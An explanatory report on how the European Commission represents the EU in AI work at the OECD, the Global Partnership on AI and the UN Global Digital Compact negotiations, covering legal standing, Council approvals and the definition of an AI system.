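# The European Commission in AI Work at the OECD, the Global Partnership on AI and the United Nations

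## Who speaks for the EU in these bodies and who must approve its commitments

The European Commission is the executive of the European Union. It proposes and enforces EU law and represents the EU abroad in most fields outside foreign and security policy. Its department for digital policy, DG CONNECT, leads on artificial intelligence (AI), including in international organisations where governments agree common definitions and principles for the technology. Much of that work takes place at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), in the Global Partnership on AI and at the United Nations. Governments set up these bodies mainly for states, and the EU is not a state. The Commission therefore needs a seat before it can make proposals, and it needs the approval of the Council of the EU, where the governments of the 27 member states decide, before it can commit the EU to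 anything agreed there.

The OECD, founded in 1961, has 38 member countries. Its committees of national officials compare policies and draft standards, including Recommendations, which are not legally binding. A government that adheres to a Recommendation makes a political commitment to its principles, and the others expect it to do its best to carry them out, according to the notes to the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019). Fourteen countries and the EU started the Global Partnership on AI in June 2020, with four working groups of experts from industry, civil society, government and universities. It joined the OECD's AI work in 2024. In the UN General Assembly, each of the 193 member states has one vote, and nearly all resolutions are recommendations, as Solacolu's legal survey of the EU's place in international organisations, *A seat at the table*,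 points out.

| Body | The EU's standing | What it may do | What it may not do |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD | Participant | Speak at any point, propose text, sit on committee bureaus | Vote, or take part in formally adopting legal acts |
| Global Partnership on AI | Member | Take part alongside member countries | The launch statement sets no separate limits for the EU |
| UN General Assembly | Observer | Speak among the major groups, circulate documents, propose amendments orally, reply once per item | Vote, co-sponsor drafts, put forward candidates |

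### The Commission's chair at the OECD

The Commission's place at the OECD comes from Supplementary Protocol No. 1, which the organisation's founding governments signed on 14 December 1960. Under the protocol, the European treaties determine who represents the European Communities, the EU's forerunners, and the Communities' executives "shall take part in the work of that Organisation" (OECD, 1960). The European Commission has since taken over the role of all three executives that the protocol lists.

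According to the OECD, the Commission's representative can speak at any point in a meeting, whereas observers often have to wait until the end. The representative can also be elected to a committee's bureau, the small group that steers its work, and can propose changes to any text, including legal acts. But the Commission has no vote, and it has no official part when the OECD Council, the members' governing body, adopts a legal act. Under Article 6 of the OECD Convention, members make Recommendations by mutual agreement, so the Commission can argue against a sentence but cannot block one that all the members want. EU funding does add weight to its arguments. *Relations with OECD and UNESCO*, a page by the European External Action Service, the EU's diplomatic service, reports that EU funds make up a third of all voluntary funding to the OECD.

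Twenty-two of the 38 OECD members are EU states, and they speak and vote for themselves. The five EU states outside the OECD are Bulgaria, Croatia, Cyprus, Malta and Romania. In October 2026, the Croatian newspaper article *Ulazak u OECD zaokružit će hrvatske strateške interese* (Jerković, 2026) described Croatia's entry as still to come. A month later, Romania's prime minister assured the OECD's secretary-general that his country wanted to join as soon as possible, according to *Romania remains fully committed to joining OECD as soon as possible* (ACTMedia, 2026).

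Bulgaria, Croatia, Cyprus, Malta and Romania are not OECD members, but the Commission's seat gives them an indirect voice there. They help to shape and approve the EU's position in Brussels, and the Commission presents it at the OECD. An EU commitment does not add them to the OECD's list of adherents. Romania itself signed up to the AI Recommendation in May 2019, when Agence Europe noted that Bulgaria, Cyprus and Croatia were missing. Malta had signed up by the end of 2023.

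### Observer rights at the General Assembly

The General Assembly gave the European Economic Community observer status in 1974. Ordinary observers spoke only after every member state had finished. This mattered less while the country holding the Council's rotating presidency presented the common European position, because it could speak as a UN member. The Treaty of Lisbon, in force from December 2009, gave this task to the EU's own representatives, who lacked a member's place on the speakers' list.

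The EU's first attempt to fix this failed in autumn 2010, when the UN General Assembly voted to postpone the EU's draft on a motion led by the Caribbean Community. Solacolu attributes the defeat partly to worry about setting a precedent for other regional blocs and partly to a feeling that the EU had not consulted enough. The second draft made the precedent attractive by allowing the Assembly to grant similar rights to other regional organisations. The United Nations reported at the time that, before the vote, speakers for the Caribbean Community, the African Union and the Arab Group described the text as a precedent. The Assembly adopted it as resolution 65/276 on 3 May 2011, by 180 votes to none with two abstentions.

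The annex to the UN General Assembly resolution *Participation of the European Union in the work of the United Nations* (2011) lets EU representatives speak among the representatives of major groups and join the general debate. They can have papers circulated directly as Assembly documents, propose amendments orally, and reply once on each item. They sit with the observers and cannot vote, co-sponsor a draft or put forward a candidate. The Assembly votes on an EU proposal only if a UN member state requests it, which is seldom a difficulty because 27 of them belong to the EU. The EU is limited more by the purpose of these rights, which is to present positions of the EU and its member states "as agreed by them", so its representative has no position to present if the 27 do not agree.

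Opinions differ on how much the EU gained. Serrano de Haro (2012), in *Participation of the European Union in the work of the United Nations*, compared the EU's new position with that of a UN member speaking for a major group, and thought the resolution could count as a major breakthrough. Solacolu calls it a procedural upgrade. Solacolu's view seems more accurate for negotiating texts, since only states can sponsor texts and vote on them.

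### Why the speaker changes

At the UN, an EU statement on AI may come from the EU delegation in New York, the country holding the Council presidency, another member state's minister or a Commission official. The treaties explain much of this. Article 17(1) of the Treaty on European Union (TEU) makes the Commission responsible for external representation, except in the common foreign and security policy and other cases set out in the treaties. Article 27(2) makes the High Representative, who heads the EEAS, responsible for representing the EU in foreign and security policy. Under Article 221 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU), EU delegations represent the Union at international organisations and work under the High Representative's authority. The delegation therefore represents the EU in New York on a permanent basis, and a commissioner or an official from DG CONNECT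 can speak when the subject is digital policy.

The member states are involved because the EU has only the legal powers, called competences, that the treaties give it. The EU and its members share competence in the internal market, which includes much AI regulation, while in education and culture the EU only supports what governments do. A UN text on AI can touch all of these fields at once. After the Lisbon Treaty, some governments, above all the United Kingdom's, blocked EU statements at the UN because they feared that letting the EU speak in a shared field would amount to handing that field over to it. The Council settled the dispute in October 2011 with what it called general arrangements. As Solacolu summarises them, every statement must make clear at the outset whether it comes from the Union, from the Union and its member states, or from the member states alone. When the states speak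 for themselves, a national minister can read the text, and no EU official is required to do so.

Who speaks also depends on the host body's rules. At the World Health Assembly, where the EU is an ordinary observer, the presidency continued to read the member states' coordinated statements during the COVID-19 pandemic. A statement's opening words are therefore a better guide to whose commitment it expresses than the speaker's job title.

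The EU's position is usually worked out well before anyone presents it. The Commission supplies the substance on digital policy, and the EEAS brings in the delegations that follow the talks locally. National officials then discuss the position in a Council working party. The Working Party on Telecommunications and Information Society handled the OECD's AI Recommendation, and a separate working party covers UN affairs. The Permanent Representatives Committee (Coreper), made up of the member states' ambassadors and their deputies, ranks above the working parties, and the ministers rank above Coreper. A government that dislikes the pace cannot always act alone. Article 4(3) TEU binds the EU and its members to sincere cooperation, and the Court of Justice found that Sweden breached it by proposing a chemical for listing under an environmental treaty while the Council was still working on a common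 position.

### Non-binding texts and the Swiss money for Croatia

Almost all the texts on AI that the EU agrees to in these three bodies are non-binding. Article 218 TFEU, which sets out how the EU concludes treaties, does not apply to such texts, and for some years the Commission thought it could sign many of them by itself. A dispute unrelated to technology settled whether it could.

Switzerland had been paying towards economic cohesion in the enlarged EU under a non-binding memorandum. In December 2012, when Croatia was about to join, the Council invited the Commission to hold the necessary discussions about a further contribution. The Commission negotiated an addendum worth 45 million Swiss francs. In October 2013 it decided to sign without going back to the Council, and in November it signed over the objections of member states. The Council sued, and ten governments supported it.

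The Council and the Commission agreed that the addendum was non-binding. The Commission argued that the Council had already set the policy in 2012, so signing was only a matter of representing the EU externally, which is the Commission's role under Article 17(1) TEU. The Court of Justice of the European Union rejected this argument in July 2016 in *Council v Commission*, case C-660/13. It reasoned that deciding to sign involves judging whether the finished text still serves the EU's interests, which nobody can do when talks open because the text does not exist yet. That judgement is therefore part of policy-making, which Article 16 TEU assigns to the Council. The Commission needs the Council's approval before signing even a text that matches the negotiating mandate exactly. The Court annulled the Commission's decision but kept its effects in place to protect the money for Croatia.

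Two months later, the Council's Legal Service read the judgment broadly. In an information note, the Council of the European Union's *Case before the Court of Justice of the European Union* (2016), it concluded that the Council must give explicit authorisation twice, once to open negotiations and once to sign. It applied this to multilateral as well as bilateral texts, and to the EEAS as well as the Commission. The Legal Service was advising the side that had won, and it went somewhat beyond the facts. The case concerned a decision to sign a bilateral text, and the Court gave some weight to the sum and duration fixed in the addendum, which a declaration of principles would not normally contain. But the Court's central reasoning, that a finished text must be assessed afresh, applies easily to an AI declaration. In both AI cases below, the Commission went to the Council first.

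### Joining the Global Partnership, 2020–21

The founders of the partnership issued a joint statement on 15 June 2020 (Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence, 2020). It listed 14 countries, four of them EU states (France, Germany, Italy and Slovenia), "and the European Union". A footnote to the EU's name read "Formal accession process ongoing".

The process was still going on eight months later. On 10 February 2021 Coreper chose a written procedure, in which governments answer by email instead of meeting. The next day the Council of the European Union, in *Signature of the Letter of Intent* (2021), asked the delegations whether they agreed that the Commission should sign the letter of intent for the EU to join. They had until noon on 15 February to answer. That day the Council recorded in *End of written procedure* (2021) that all of them had agreed.

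The EU was a "founding member in 2020" in a political sense, since the other founders named it as one of them on the first day and it shared in the launch statement. But the phrase is premature as a description of the EU's formal position. In February 2021 the Council still used the words "to join" about the EU, although the partnership's first plenary of experts, planned for December 2020, should already have taken place by then. The Council also approved something narrower than the phrase "accession process" might suggest, since it cleared the Commission to sign a letter of intent, not a treaty.

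### Adhering to the OECD Recommendation, 2024

The second approval was much faster. On 4 April 2024 the OECD's Digital Policy Committee approved a revised draft of the AI Recommendation that took account of generative AI. On 19 April the Commission told the Council that it intended to declare the EU's adherence at the OECD's ministerial meeting of 2–3 May, subject to the Council's approval. On 23 April it briefed the telecommunications working party on the background, and no delegation had reservations about the substance or the procedure.

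The Council's secretariat sent the matter to Coreper the same day. Its note, the Council of the European Union's *EU's adherence to the OECD Draft Recommendation on Artificial Intelligence* (2024), attached the condition that the OECD Secretariat accept a declaration, which the Commission would issue on the EU's behalf after the OECD had adopted the text. The condition follows from the Commission's status at the OECD. Members can commit themselves by adopting a Recommendation, but the Commission takes no official part in the adoption, so the EU has to adhere separately.

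Coreper approved the EU's adherence to the OECD AI Principles on 26 April. The Council of the European Union's *List of 'A' items* (2024) has the adherence as item 9 for 29 April, ten days after the Commission's notice. Ministers adopt "A" items without debate, and any formation of the Council can do so. Agriculture and fisheries ministers met in Luxembourg that day, and the Council of the European Union's *Draft minutes* (2024) record that they adopted the whole list, including the EU's adherence.

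The member states were approving a text that the OECD committee had already closed. They could still have refused adherence, but they had little room to change the wording. The 22 with OECD seats had been given a chance to do that in Paris, and the other five a much weaker one. The secretariat's note also does not mention any earlier authorisation for the Commission to negotiate the revision, which was the first of the two approvals the Legal Service had thought necessary in 2016. Under the same list of "A" items, the Council gave that kind of authorisation for the water declaration.

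The OECD's ministerial meeting adopted the revised Recommendation on 3 May, and the OECD (2024) announced that the Recommendation had "47 adherents now including the EU".

For almost five years, the EU took part in the OECD's work on its AI Recommendation and supported the result without formally committing itself to it. When 42 countries signed the original text in May 2019, the OECD announced that the Principles had "the backing of the European Commission", in a statement reproduced in AIhub's *Forty-two countries adopt new OECD Principles on Artificial Intelligence* (2019). In a report dated 24 April 2024 on how governments had carried out the Recommendation, the OECD (2024) counted 46 adherents, its 38 members and eight other countries, and mentioned the EU separately as a further contributor to its database of AI policies. The EU joined the Global Partnership during this period, although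 the Partnership's founders had pledged in 2020 to follow the values set out in the Recommendation.

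## Setting a common standard at the OECD: the definition of AI, the principles and the merged Global Partnership

The Recommendation that the EU adhered to in May 2024 contains ten principles. Five address everyone who develops or uses AI and call for inclusive growth and well-being, human-centred values and fairness, transparency and explainability, robustness and safety, and accountability. The other five call on governments to invest in AI research, foster a digital ecosystem for AI, adopt policies that enable it, prepare workers for changes in the labour market, and cooperate internationally. According to the OECD, more than 50 experts from government, industry, trade unions, civil society and universities did the preparatory work. In June 2019, the G20's leaders endorsed principles based on the Recommendation.

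Five years later, the OECD's review found the Recommendation "fit for purpose overall" but said it did not address several problems that generative AI had made pressing. The review proposed new wording on misinformation and disinformation, on misuse, and on uses outside a system's intended purpose. It also proposed clarifying what information developers and operators should disclose, and adding mechanisms for dealing with harmful or undesired behaviour at any stage of a system's life. Its editorial proposals included moving the passages on traceability and risk management under accountability and replacing "metrics" with "indicators". After ministers adopted the revised Recommendation, the OECD's *Evolving with innovation* listed safety, privacy, intellectual property and information integrity as the revision's main themes.

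It is hard to tell what the Commission wanted from this revision. The OECD sent a questionnaire to the delegates on its AI working party in December 2023, but published most of the answers without naming the countries that gave them. The Commission's wishes are much easier to trace in the definition of an AI system, because it had published its own definition two years before the OECD revised the one in the Recommendation.

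### Four definitions of an AI system

The definition of AI sets the scope of voluntary principles in the OECD Recommendation, but in the AI Act it helps decide who has legal duties, so each word matters more there. *The legal concept of artificial intelligence* (Trincado Castán, 2024) points out that the Commission's April 2021 proposal borrowed from the OECD's 2019 wording but departed from it in two main ways. The proposal replaced "machine-based system" with "software" and required that developers had used a technique listed in an annex.

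| Element | OECD, 2019 | Commission proposal, 2021 | OECD, November 2023 | AI Act, Article 3(1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of thing | Machine-based system | Software | Machine-based system | Machine-based system |
| Technique | None named | At least one from Annex I | None named | None named |
| Objectives | Human-defined | Human-defined | Explicit or implicit | Explicit or implicit |
| Operation | Makes outputs | Generates outputs | Infers from input how to generate outputs | Infers from input how to generate outputs |
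| Outputs | Predictions, recommendations, decisions | The same, plus content | The same, plus content | The same, plus content |
| Environment | Real or virtual | Whatever the system interacts with | Physical or virtual | Physical or virtual |
| Autonomy | Designed for varying levels | Not in the definition | Levels differ between systems | Designed for varying levels |
| Adaptiveness after deployment | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Levels differ between systems | Optional ("may exhibit") |

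Annex I had three parts: machine learning; logic- and knowledge-based approaches; and a mixed group of statistical approaches, Bayesian estimation, and search and optimisation methods. The mixed group caused most of the trouble, because ordinary programs also use statistics and search, and critics objected that almost any software would qualify. Others feared that a closed list would miss techniques not yet invented. The final Act has no such annex.

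"Infers" is the most important addition. The OECD's explanation of the 2023 changes describes inference as computing an output by passing an input through one or more models and algorithms. An image-recognition network does this when it turns pixels into a label. The AI Act also uses the word to separate AI from ordinary software. Recital 12 extends inference to a system's capacity to derive models or algorithms from data, and excludes systems that only execute rules defined by people. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) accordingly apply "infers how to" to the phase when developers build a system as well as to its later use.

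The word "content" makes clear that the definition covers generative AI. The OECD regards text, images and video as technically a subset of predictions, recommendations or decisions, so the word probably clarifies the scope more than it widens it. The European Parliament had wanted to treat content as a kind of prediction. Trincado Castán prefers to have "content" in the article itself, because a recital only helps to interpret the law.

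"Implicit objectives" replaces the requirement that people define a system's goals. One OECD example is a large language model, which acquires its objectives partly by imitating human text and partly from human feedback during training. No programmer writes those objectives down, so the 2019 wording fitted such models badly. Another is a self-driving car that follows traffic rules and so has the implicit objective of protecting lives, though it does not "know" this. According to Trincado Castán, critics including the philosopher Luciano Floridi objected that the change opens the door to science-fiction scenarios of machines with goals of their own.

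"Adaptiveness" has the least effect on which systems count as AI. It refers to systems that keep learning in use, such as a voice recogniser that adjusts to its user. The Act says only that a system "may" do this, so a system that never changes after release can still qualify.

The two current definitions also differ on autonomy. The OECD dropped "designed to operate with varying levels" because readers might think that a single system's autonomy had to change over time, but the EU's legislators kept the phrase. They also put autonomy in the main definition, and the Commission treats some degree of it as a necessary condition. The OECD's text mentions autonomy in a second sentence, which describes how AI systems differ from one another.

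### A chess program as a test

A traditional chess program shows how much the shared wording leaves open to interpretation. Such a program uses a method called minimax and learns nothing from data. It works through its possible moves, the opponent's replies, its own answers to those, and so on to a certain depth. It then scores the resulting positions with a formula that a programmer wrote, and chooses the move that leaves it best placed if the opponent always replies with the best move.

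The program fits the OECD's 2019 definition quite easily because people set its objective, it makes decisions, and it acts in a virtual environment without anyone choosing its moves. It also fits the Commission's 2021 proposal, because Annex I included search methods. Under the 2023 definition, it takes the position on the board as input and computes an output from it, which is what the OECD means by inference. Article 3(1) of the AI Act uses the same words, so the program should fit that definition too.

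The Commission disagrees. It approved draft guidelines on the definition on 6 February 2025 and formally adopted them on 29 July. The guidelines list systems that fall outside the definition, including "classical heuristics", with a minimax chess program as an example. The Commission reasons that the program applies predefined rules and can assess a position without prior learning from data, and that heuristic methods may adapt and generalise less well than systems that learn.

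These reasons are hard to reconcile with the rest of the guidelines. The Commission counts early medical expert systems as AI, although they too work from what human experts encoded and learn nothing from data. It also lists "search and optimisation methods" among the approaches that enable inference, and accepts that a system need not adapt. Minimax compares numbers, but the scoring formula that produces them is encoded knowledge about chess, much as an expert system contains encoded knowledge about medicine.

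This matters little for chess, because the Act places no obligations on the great majority of AI systems. It could matter more for older statistical tools used in sensitive fields. The guidelines exclude some systems that do no more than "basic data processing", and treat long-established use as one indication of this. Neither Article 3(1) nor the OECD's definition makes a system's age a criterion. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice can settle the matter. For now, a system could count as AI under the OECD Recommendation but not under the AI Act, even though the two definitions are nearly identical.

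### Who influenced whom

The EU's legislators spent more than two years moving back towards the OECD's approach. In 2022 many member states found the proposed definition too broad and ambiguous, according to an internal document quoted by StandICT.eu. That July the Council presidency offered a compromise that kept the OECD's basic concepts but confined them to machine learning and knowledge-based techniques, as Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, Czech Presidency of EU Council wants to review European Commission’s powers* reported. The Parliament's negotiators went further and by March 2023 had agreed on what was in effect the OECD definition, according to Biometric Update's *EU AI Act definition of AI aligns with OECD definition*. In late September, the law firm Morgan Lewis' *EU AI Act* (2023) noted that the Council and the Parliament had still not agreed on the definition of AI.

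By then the OECD was revising its own text. It had to report on the Recommendation within five years of adoption, but its members decided to update the definition "urgently", before the full report was ready. The OECD's technical reason was that the definition should cover newer systems properly. Its strategic reason was that this was a good moment to align the definition with rules the EU and Japan were preparing. The OECD Council adopted the new wording on 8 November 2023. On 9 December, the EU's negotiators reached a provisional deal on the Act. The European Parliament's *Artificial intelligence act* describes the definition in that deal as aligned with the OECD's revised one.

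The EU's negotiators seem to have deliberately waited for the OECD. *OECD's Revised AI Definition* reports that they suspended their talks on the definition until the OECD had finished, and that EU policymakers had seen the new wording by mid-October. The article reworks a Euractiv news report and is a weak source, but the dates fit its account.

Several of the new phrases had appeared in EU drafts first. Trincado Castán traces "content" to the Commission's proposal, "infer" to the Council's text, and "implicit" objectives and "physical" environments to the Parliament's. This order of publication does not prove that the EU wrote the OECD's definition and then adopted it as an international standard. The Parliament's negotiators knew that a revision was coming and tried to anticipate it, according to *OECD's Revised AI Definition*, so they may have taken some phrases from ideas already circulating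 at the OECD. "Adaptiveness" was in neither the Commission's proposal nor the Parliament's text, and reached the Act after the OECD had taken it up. Most likely, officials who were following both negotiations passed the same ideas back and forth.

The Commission's role in the 2023 revision is only partly documented, and the claim that it steered the revision is plausible but unproven. Its April 2021 proposal included "content" well before ChatGPT made generative AI a political subject, but the Commission lost on its two most distinctive choices, "software" and the annex of techniques. It took part in the three-way talks on the Act in Brussels and could propose wording at the OECD. However, the OECD credits the changes to "OECD countries", and its explanation does not attribute any phrase to the Commission or to a particular government.

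Other lawmakers have also used the OECD's definition. A December 2023 draft of the Council of Europe's convention on AI had an identical one. The United States had written much of the 2019 version into a 2020 law, and President Biden's executive order on AI relied on that law on 30 October 2023, nine days before the OECD replaced the 2019 version. The Commission's guidelines refer readers to the OECD's (2024) explanatory memorandum on the new definition.

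### Shared databases and websites

The Commission and the OECD also work together beyond negotiating texts, though the Commission's role varies. The EU is only a contributor to the OECD's database of national AI policies, for which contact points in each jurisdiction report new measures twice a year. In January 2024 the database held 1,020 initiatives from 70 jurisdictions, by the OECD's count. The Commission is more clearly a partner in GlobalPolicy.AI, a website and coalition that the OECD founded with seven other intergovernmental organisations, including the Council of Europe and UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture. The partners keep one another informed about their AI work and try to make the results compatible.

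### The Global Partnership before and after the merger

Unlike the OECD's committees, the Global Partnership on AI was meant to have experts run research and pilot projects on the subjects that the Recommendation covers in general terms. The OECD's *Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI)* (2026) lists the Partnership's four original working groups as responsible AI, data governance, the future of work, and innovation and commercialisation. Centres in Montréal and Paris supported them, and one in Tokyo joined later. Canada, France and Japan each pay for their own centre.

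The Partnership had its own ministerial council, but the OECD hosted its secretariat under an agreement with Canada and France that was to expire in December 2023. Members tried to negotiate a new agreement that year and failed. They extended the old one by six months to gain time. A working group, initially of 18 members, met five times between January and May 2024. The secretariat recounts this history in a concept note (GPAI, 2024) but does not explain why the negotiations failed.

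The working group offered two options. The Partnership could keep its structure and move its secretariat out of the OECD, or it could form a joint body with the OECD and keep its name. The members' executive council chose the joint body on 7 March 2024. This option would save money because the OECD would no longer run two overlapping secretariats. Members had been paying €54,000 a year towards the Partnership's secretariat. Under the new arrangement, members outside the OECD would pay €20,000, and the OECD's core budget would cover most of the rest. The merger took effect in July 2024.

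The main difficulty was the standing of countries such as India, which belonged to the Partnership but not to the OECD. The solution was "equal footing", which the concept note defines as no distinctions between members in any aspect of the Partnership's operation. One member, which the note does not name, asked for more clarity on this point and on who would oversee the budget. The promise is real but limited, because the joint body works under OECD rules of procedure and its budget is ultimately part of the OECD's overall budget, which the Partnership has no power to adopt.

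Three bodies now govern the Partnership:

- The Council brings ministers together to set the general direction.
- The Plenary meets at least twice a year, approves the work programme and publications, and admits new members. It decides by consensus.
- The Steering Group prepares the Plenary's decisions but takes none itself.

Business, trade unions, civil society and the expert centres have seats in the Steering Group and attend the Plenary as observers, which makes the Partnership more open to participants from outside government than most intergovernmental bodies. A single community of experts sits below these bodies. It was formed from the Partnership's four groups and the OECD's own network, whose groups covered subjects such as AI incidents, computing power and climate, and risk. The expert centres can run projects outside the agreed programme under a related brand, once members have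 had three weeks to comment.

Before the merger, the EU had more influence in the OECD's AI work than in the Partnership. In June 2024 it was one of 14 members of the bureau of the OECD's working party on AI. The Partnership's steering committee consisted of India, Japan, Serbia, the United Kingdom and the United States, so neither the EU nor any EU government sat on it. The Partnership's transitional plan combined the bureau and the committee into the new Steering Group for the rest of 2024, which gave the EU a seat. The plan also allows the EU to chair the Plenary.

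By 2026 the Partnership had 46 member countries plus the EU, according to the OECD's *About the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI)*. Twenty-three of the countries are EU states: Malta and the 22 that belong to the OECD. Bulgaria, Croatia, Cyprus and Romania are not members. The OECD marks the EU with an asterisk and explains that it takes part under the 1960 protocol that also governs its place at the OECD. Neither this explanation nor the concept note makes clear whether the EU could block a consensus that all 46 countries supported.

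The Partnership is still active. Its Council met in New Delhi in February 2026, alongside India's AI summit, and its community has grown to more than 500 experts. The EU has a seat, but what it does there is much less clear, because the OECD's accounts of the Partnership do not credit it with proposing or leading any particular project.

### The charge that these are rich countries' clubs

Critics have long called the OECD a club for wealthy nations, and the software company iubenda repeats the label in its account of the new AI definition. The Partnership's membership gives this criticism some support. Of its 46 member countries, 38 belong to the OECD. The other eight are Argentina, Brazil, India, Malta, Saudi Arabia, Senegal, Serbia and Singapore. Senegal is the only African member, and China does not belong. Applicants must adhere to the Recommendation, show that they can nominate qualified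 experts, pay the annual fee, and win the consent of every existing member. The fee is small for a government, but poor countries may find it harder to provide the experts.

Critics are largely right that endorsing a text others wrote is a weaker form of participation than helping to write it. Defenders can point out that support for the principles extends beyond the members of the OECD and the Partnership. The G20, which includes China, endorsed principles drawn from them, and Egypt and Peru have adhered to the Recommendation without joining either body. The merger also improved the position of countries like India and Senegal, which now have the same formal say over the joint AI programme as OECD members.

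The complaint that the principles have had little effect is harder to judge. The OECD counted 41 adherents with a national AI strategy by January 2024, up from only a few countries in 2017, but governments had many other reasons to write one. Adherents said that their main difficulty was turning such general principles into practical measures, and several thought that advanced AI also needed regulation. The survey evidence is also thin, since only 17 respondents ranked the opportunities of generative AI and only seven ranked its risks. The OECD replies that countries can adapt voluntary principles to their own circumstances and that adopting them is still a strong commitment, but neither point shows that the principles changed what any government did.

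The definition is better evidence of influence. EU legislators had taken a different approach in their own draft definition, but they replaced it with the OECD's wording, which they put into a binding law with only small changes.

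## Negotiating the UN Global Digital Compact

UN Secretary-General António Guterres proposed a Global Digital Compact in *Our Common Agenda*, his 2021 report on international cooperation, for adoption at a Summit of the Future in September 2024. In the negotiations, the EU presented its ideas on AI to all 193 UN members, who were also bargaining over internet access, human rights online, data and development funding. At the OECD, the Commission had worked on a short text with governments that mostly shared the EU's outlook.

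Consultation before drafting drew more than 400 written contributions in 2023, according to UNCTAD's *Global Digital Compact ‘zero draft’* (2024), a set of slides from the UN's trade and development body. Two ambassadors, known as co-facilitators, ran the process and wrote the drafts. Sweden's ambassador served throughout, first with Rwanda's and then with Zambia's. The United Nations (2024) circulated their first version, the "zero draft", on 1 April 2024 for presentation to members and observers. Revisions followed on 15 May, 26 June and 11 July.

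The co-facilitators put the third revision under a silence procedure, meaning that it would count as agreed unless a delegation objected by 16 July. Surasky's *Error 404-Global Digital Compact Not Found* (2024) lists the EU, the G77, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand among those that objected, but does not specify which paragraphs each opposed. By then, the talks were being held in private. According to *Global Digital Compact revision 4* (2024), an analysis by the internet research group DNSRF, people outside government had no formal chance to comment between May and 22 August. A fourth revision leaked on 28 August.

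Russia made a last attempt to change the outcome at the summit on 22 September by proposing an amendment to the Pact for the Future, the summit's main document, to which the Compact is annexed. The amendment would have barred the UN from intervening in matters within a state's domestic jurisdiction and, according to UN News' *Pact for the Future* (2024), also stressed the primacy of talks between governments. The Republic of the Congo moved that the Assembly take no action on the amendment. Friedrich Naumann Foundation's *Global Digital Compact adopted by UN Member States* (2024) reports that the motion passed by 143 votes to 7, with 15 abstentions, including China's. The Assembly then adopted the Pact and the Compact without a vote.

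### What endorsement means without a vote

The Compact is a political commitment, not a treaty. The EU's 27 member states joined the consensus as UN members, while the EU, as an observer, took no part in the decision. The follow-up chapter, reproduced in ITU's *Enhance international governance of artificial intelligence for the benefit of humanity*, invites regional organisations, companies, academics and civil society groups to endorse the Compact voluntarily.

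For the EU, endorsement is therefore a public promise to support a finished text. It creates no legal duty and gives the EU no say over the wording. As with the Swiss contribution, the Commission would probably need the Council's consent before endorsing on the EU's behalf. The EU's real chance to influence the Compact came earlier, when it could present one position for 27 governments whose agreement the co-facilitators needed.

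### The AI Act as an opening position

The EU set out that position in the Council of the European Union's *European Union Contribution to the Global Digital Compact* (2023). The Council's working party on UN affairs agreed the document on 8 March 2023, so the governments had approved even its descriptions of the Commission's own work.

In the chapter on AI, the European Union (2023) described the Commission's proposed AI Act at length. The Act would ban a few uses, such as general social scoring by public authorities and AI that manipulates people subliminally in harmful ways. It would set requirements for high-risk systems, including good data, documentation and human oversight, and require that people be told when they are dealing with a chatbot or a deepfake. Codes of conduct for low-risk systems would be voluntary. The EU expected the Compact to reflect its "human-centric and balanced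 approach" throughout a system's life, from design to use.

The chapter also covered lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a person choosing each one. The EU wanted the Compact to reflect its view that people must decide on the use of lethal force, control the weapons they use and remain accountable for them.

This gave the co-facilitators a good account of a law that the EU had not yet passed, but little wording that 193 governments could adopt. The AI chapter also offered little guidance on new UN institutions and money, the subjects of the hardest arguments in 2024.

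### Three statements, December 2023 to July 2024

The EU's next statements covered only principles. In December 2023, the European Union's *EU Statement* (2023) called for ethical AI in line with UNESCO's Recommendation, human rights safeguards from the design stage onwards, and policies to make AI complement human labour rather than replace it. It described the AI Act as "recently adopted", although negotiators had reached only a provisional deal two days earlier.

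In February 2024, Stavros Lambrinidis, head of the EU delegation in New York, listed seven priorities for the EU and its member states, with AI fifth. The European Union's *EU Statement* (2024) asked for a risk-based and human rights-based approach, consistent with UNESCO's text and the OECD Principles, and cited the AI Act as an example. It also supported a proposed advisory service on technology at the UN's human rights office.

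By 1 July the EU had drafts to respond to, and Lambrinidis was much more specific. The delegation was still studying the five-day-old second revision. Speaking again for the EU and its member states, he regretted the weakening of human rights language and asked for stronger wording on the advisory service (European Union, 2024). The EU would not support "centralized multilateral structures" that pushed non-governmental participants aside, or an intergovernmental framework for data governance. He said it still did not understand what an AI fund would add. The EU took no side on the scientific panel and looked forward to a more detailed discussion. He called it a panel on "AI and emerging technologies", although the second revision had already narrowed its remit to AI alone.

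Autonomous weapons do not appear in any of the three statements. The EU seems to have stopped pressing the issue in these talks, at least in public.

### State-led governance and the AI fund

The Group of 77 is a coalition of more than 130 developing countries that usually speaks together with China at the UN. In a statement on 12 February 2024, it insisted that the process remain "Member State driven" and that the UN lead on AI governance (Group of 77, 2024). It also asked that the Compact reaffirm each state's sovereign right to set its own rules for internet use. On 29 February, it also called for international rules on data governance and for the UN to monitor whether developing countries received finance, technology and training (Group of 77, 2024).

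The EU replied that governments depend on engineers, companies, researchers and civil society to understand digital technology, so governance should be decentralised enough to include them. The two positions overlapped, since the G77 accepted a multistakeholder approach to the internet, with each participant keeping to its own role, and the EU was itself negotiating in a forum of states. They disagreed mainly about who should make decisions after consultation.

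In May the co-facilitators moved towards the G77's position. The first revision of the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact* replaced a proposed AI dialogue open to outside experts with a contact group of government representatives, and provided for talks on a framework for international data governance, with consensus by 2030. The Group of 77 (2024) noted that the draft included several of its key points. The group was less successful on technology transfer, which it wanted on terms favourable to developing countries. The EU had argued in December that protecting intellectual property encourages transfer, and the co-facilitators settled on "mutually agreed terms" in the drafts.

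Negotiators clashed more directly over money. The zero draft of the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact* (2024) called on the Secretary-General to set up a Global Fund for AI, with a target of $100 million at its launch in 2025. The fund would pay for training, computing capacity and data sets. In its February statements, the G77 had not asked for an AI fund by name, but the proposal suited its demand for financing that others could track. The EU objected that the fund would divert scarce money from existing instruments, and pointed to the aid and investment it already provided.

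That objection has some force, since $100 million buys little computing power when many countries share it, and a new fund needs its own administration. But the zero draft provided for voluntary contributions, including from companies and foundations, so the fund need not have taken money from aid budgets. The EU also did not show that existing instruments were meeting the need. *Input at the Virtual Consultation on Rev. 3* (2024), by the Indian civil society group IT for Change, criticised the later draft for not mentioning a development financing stimulus and for preserving the status quo on data.

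### Requests and results

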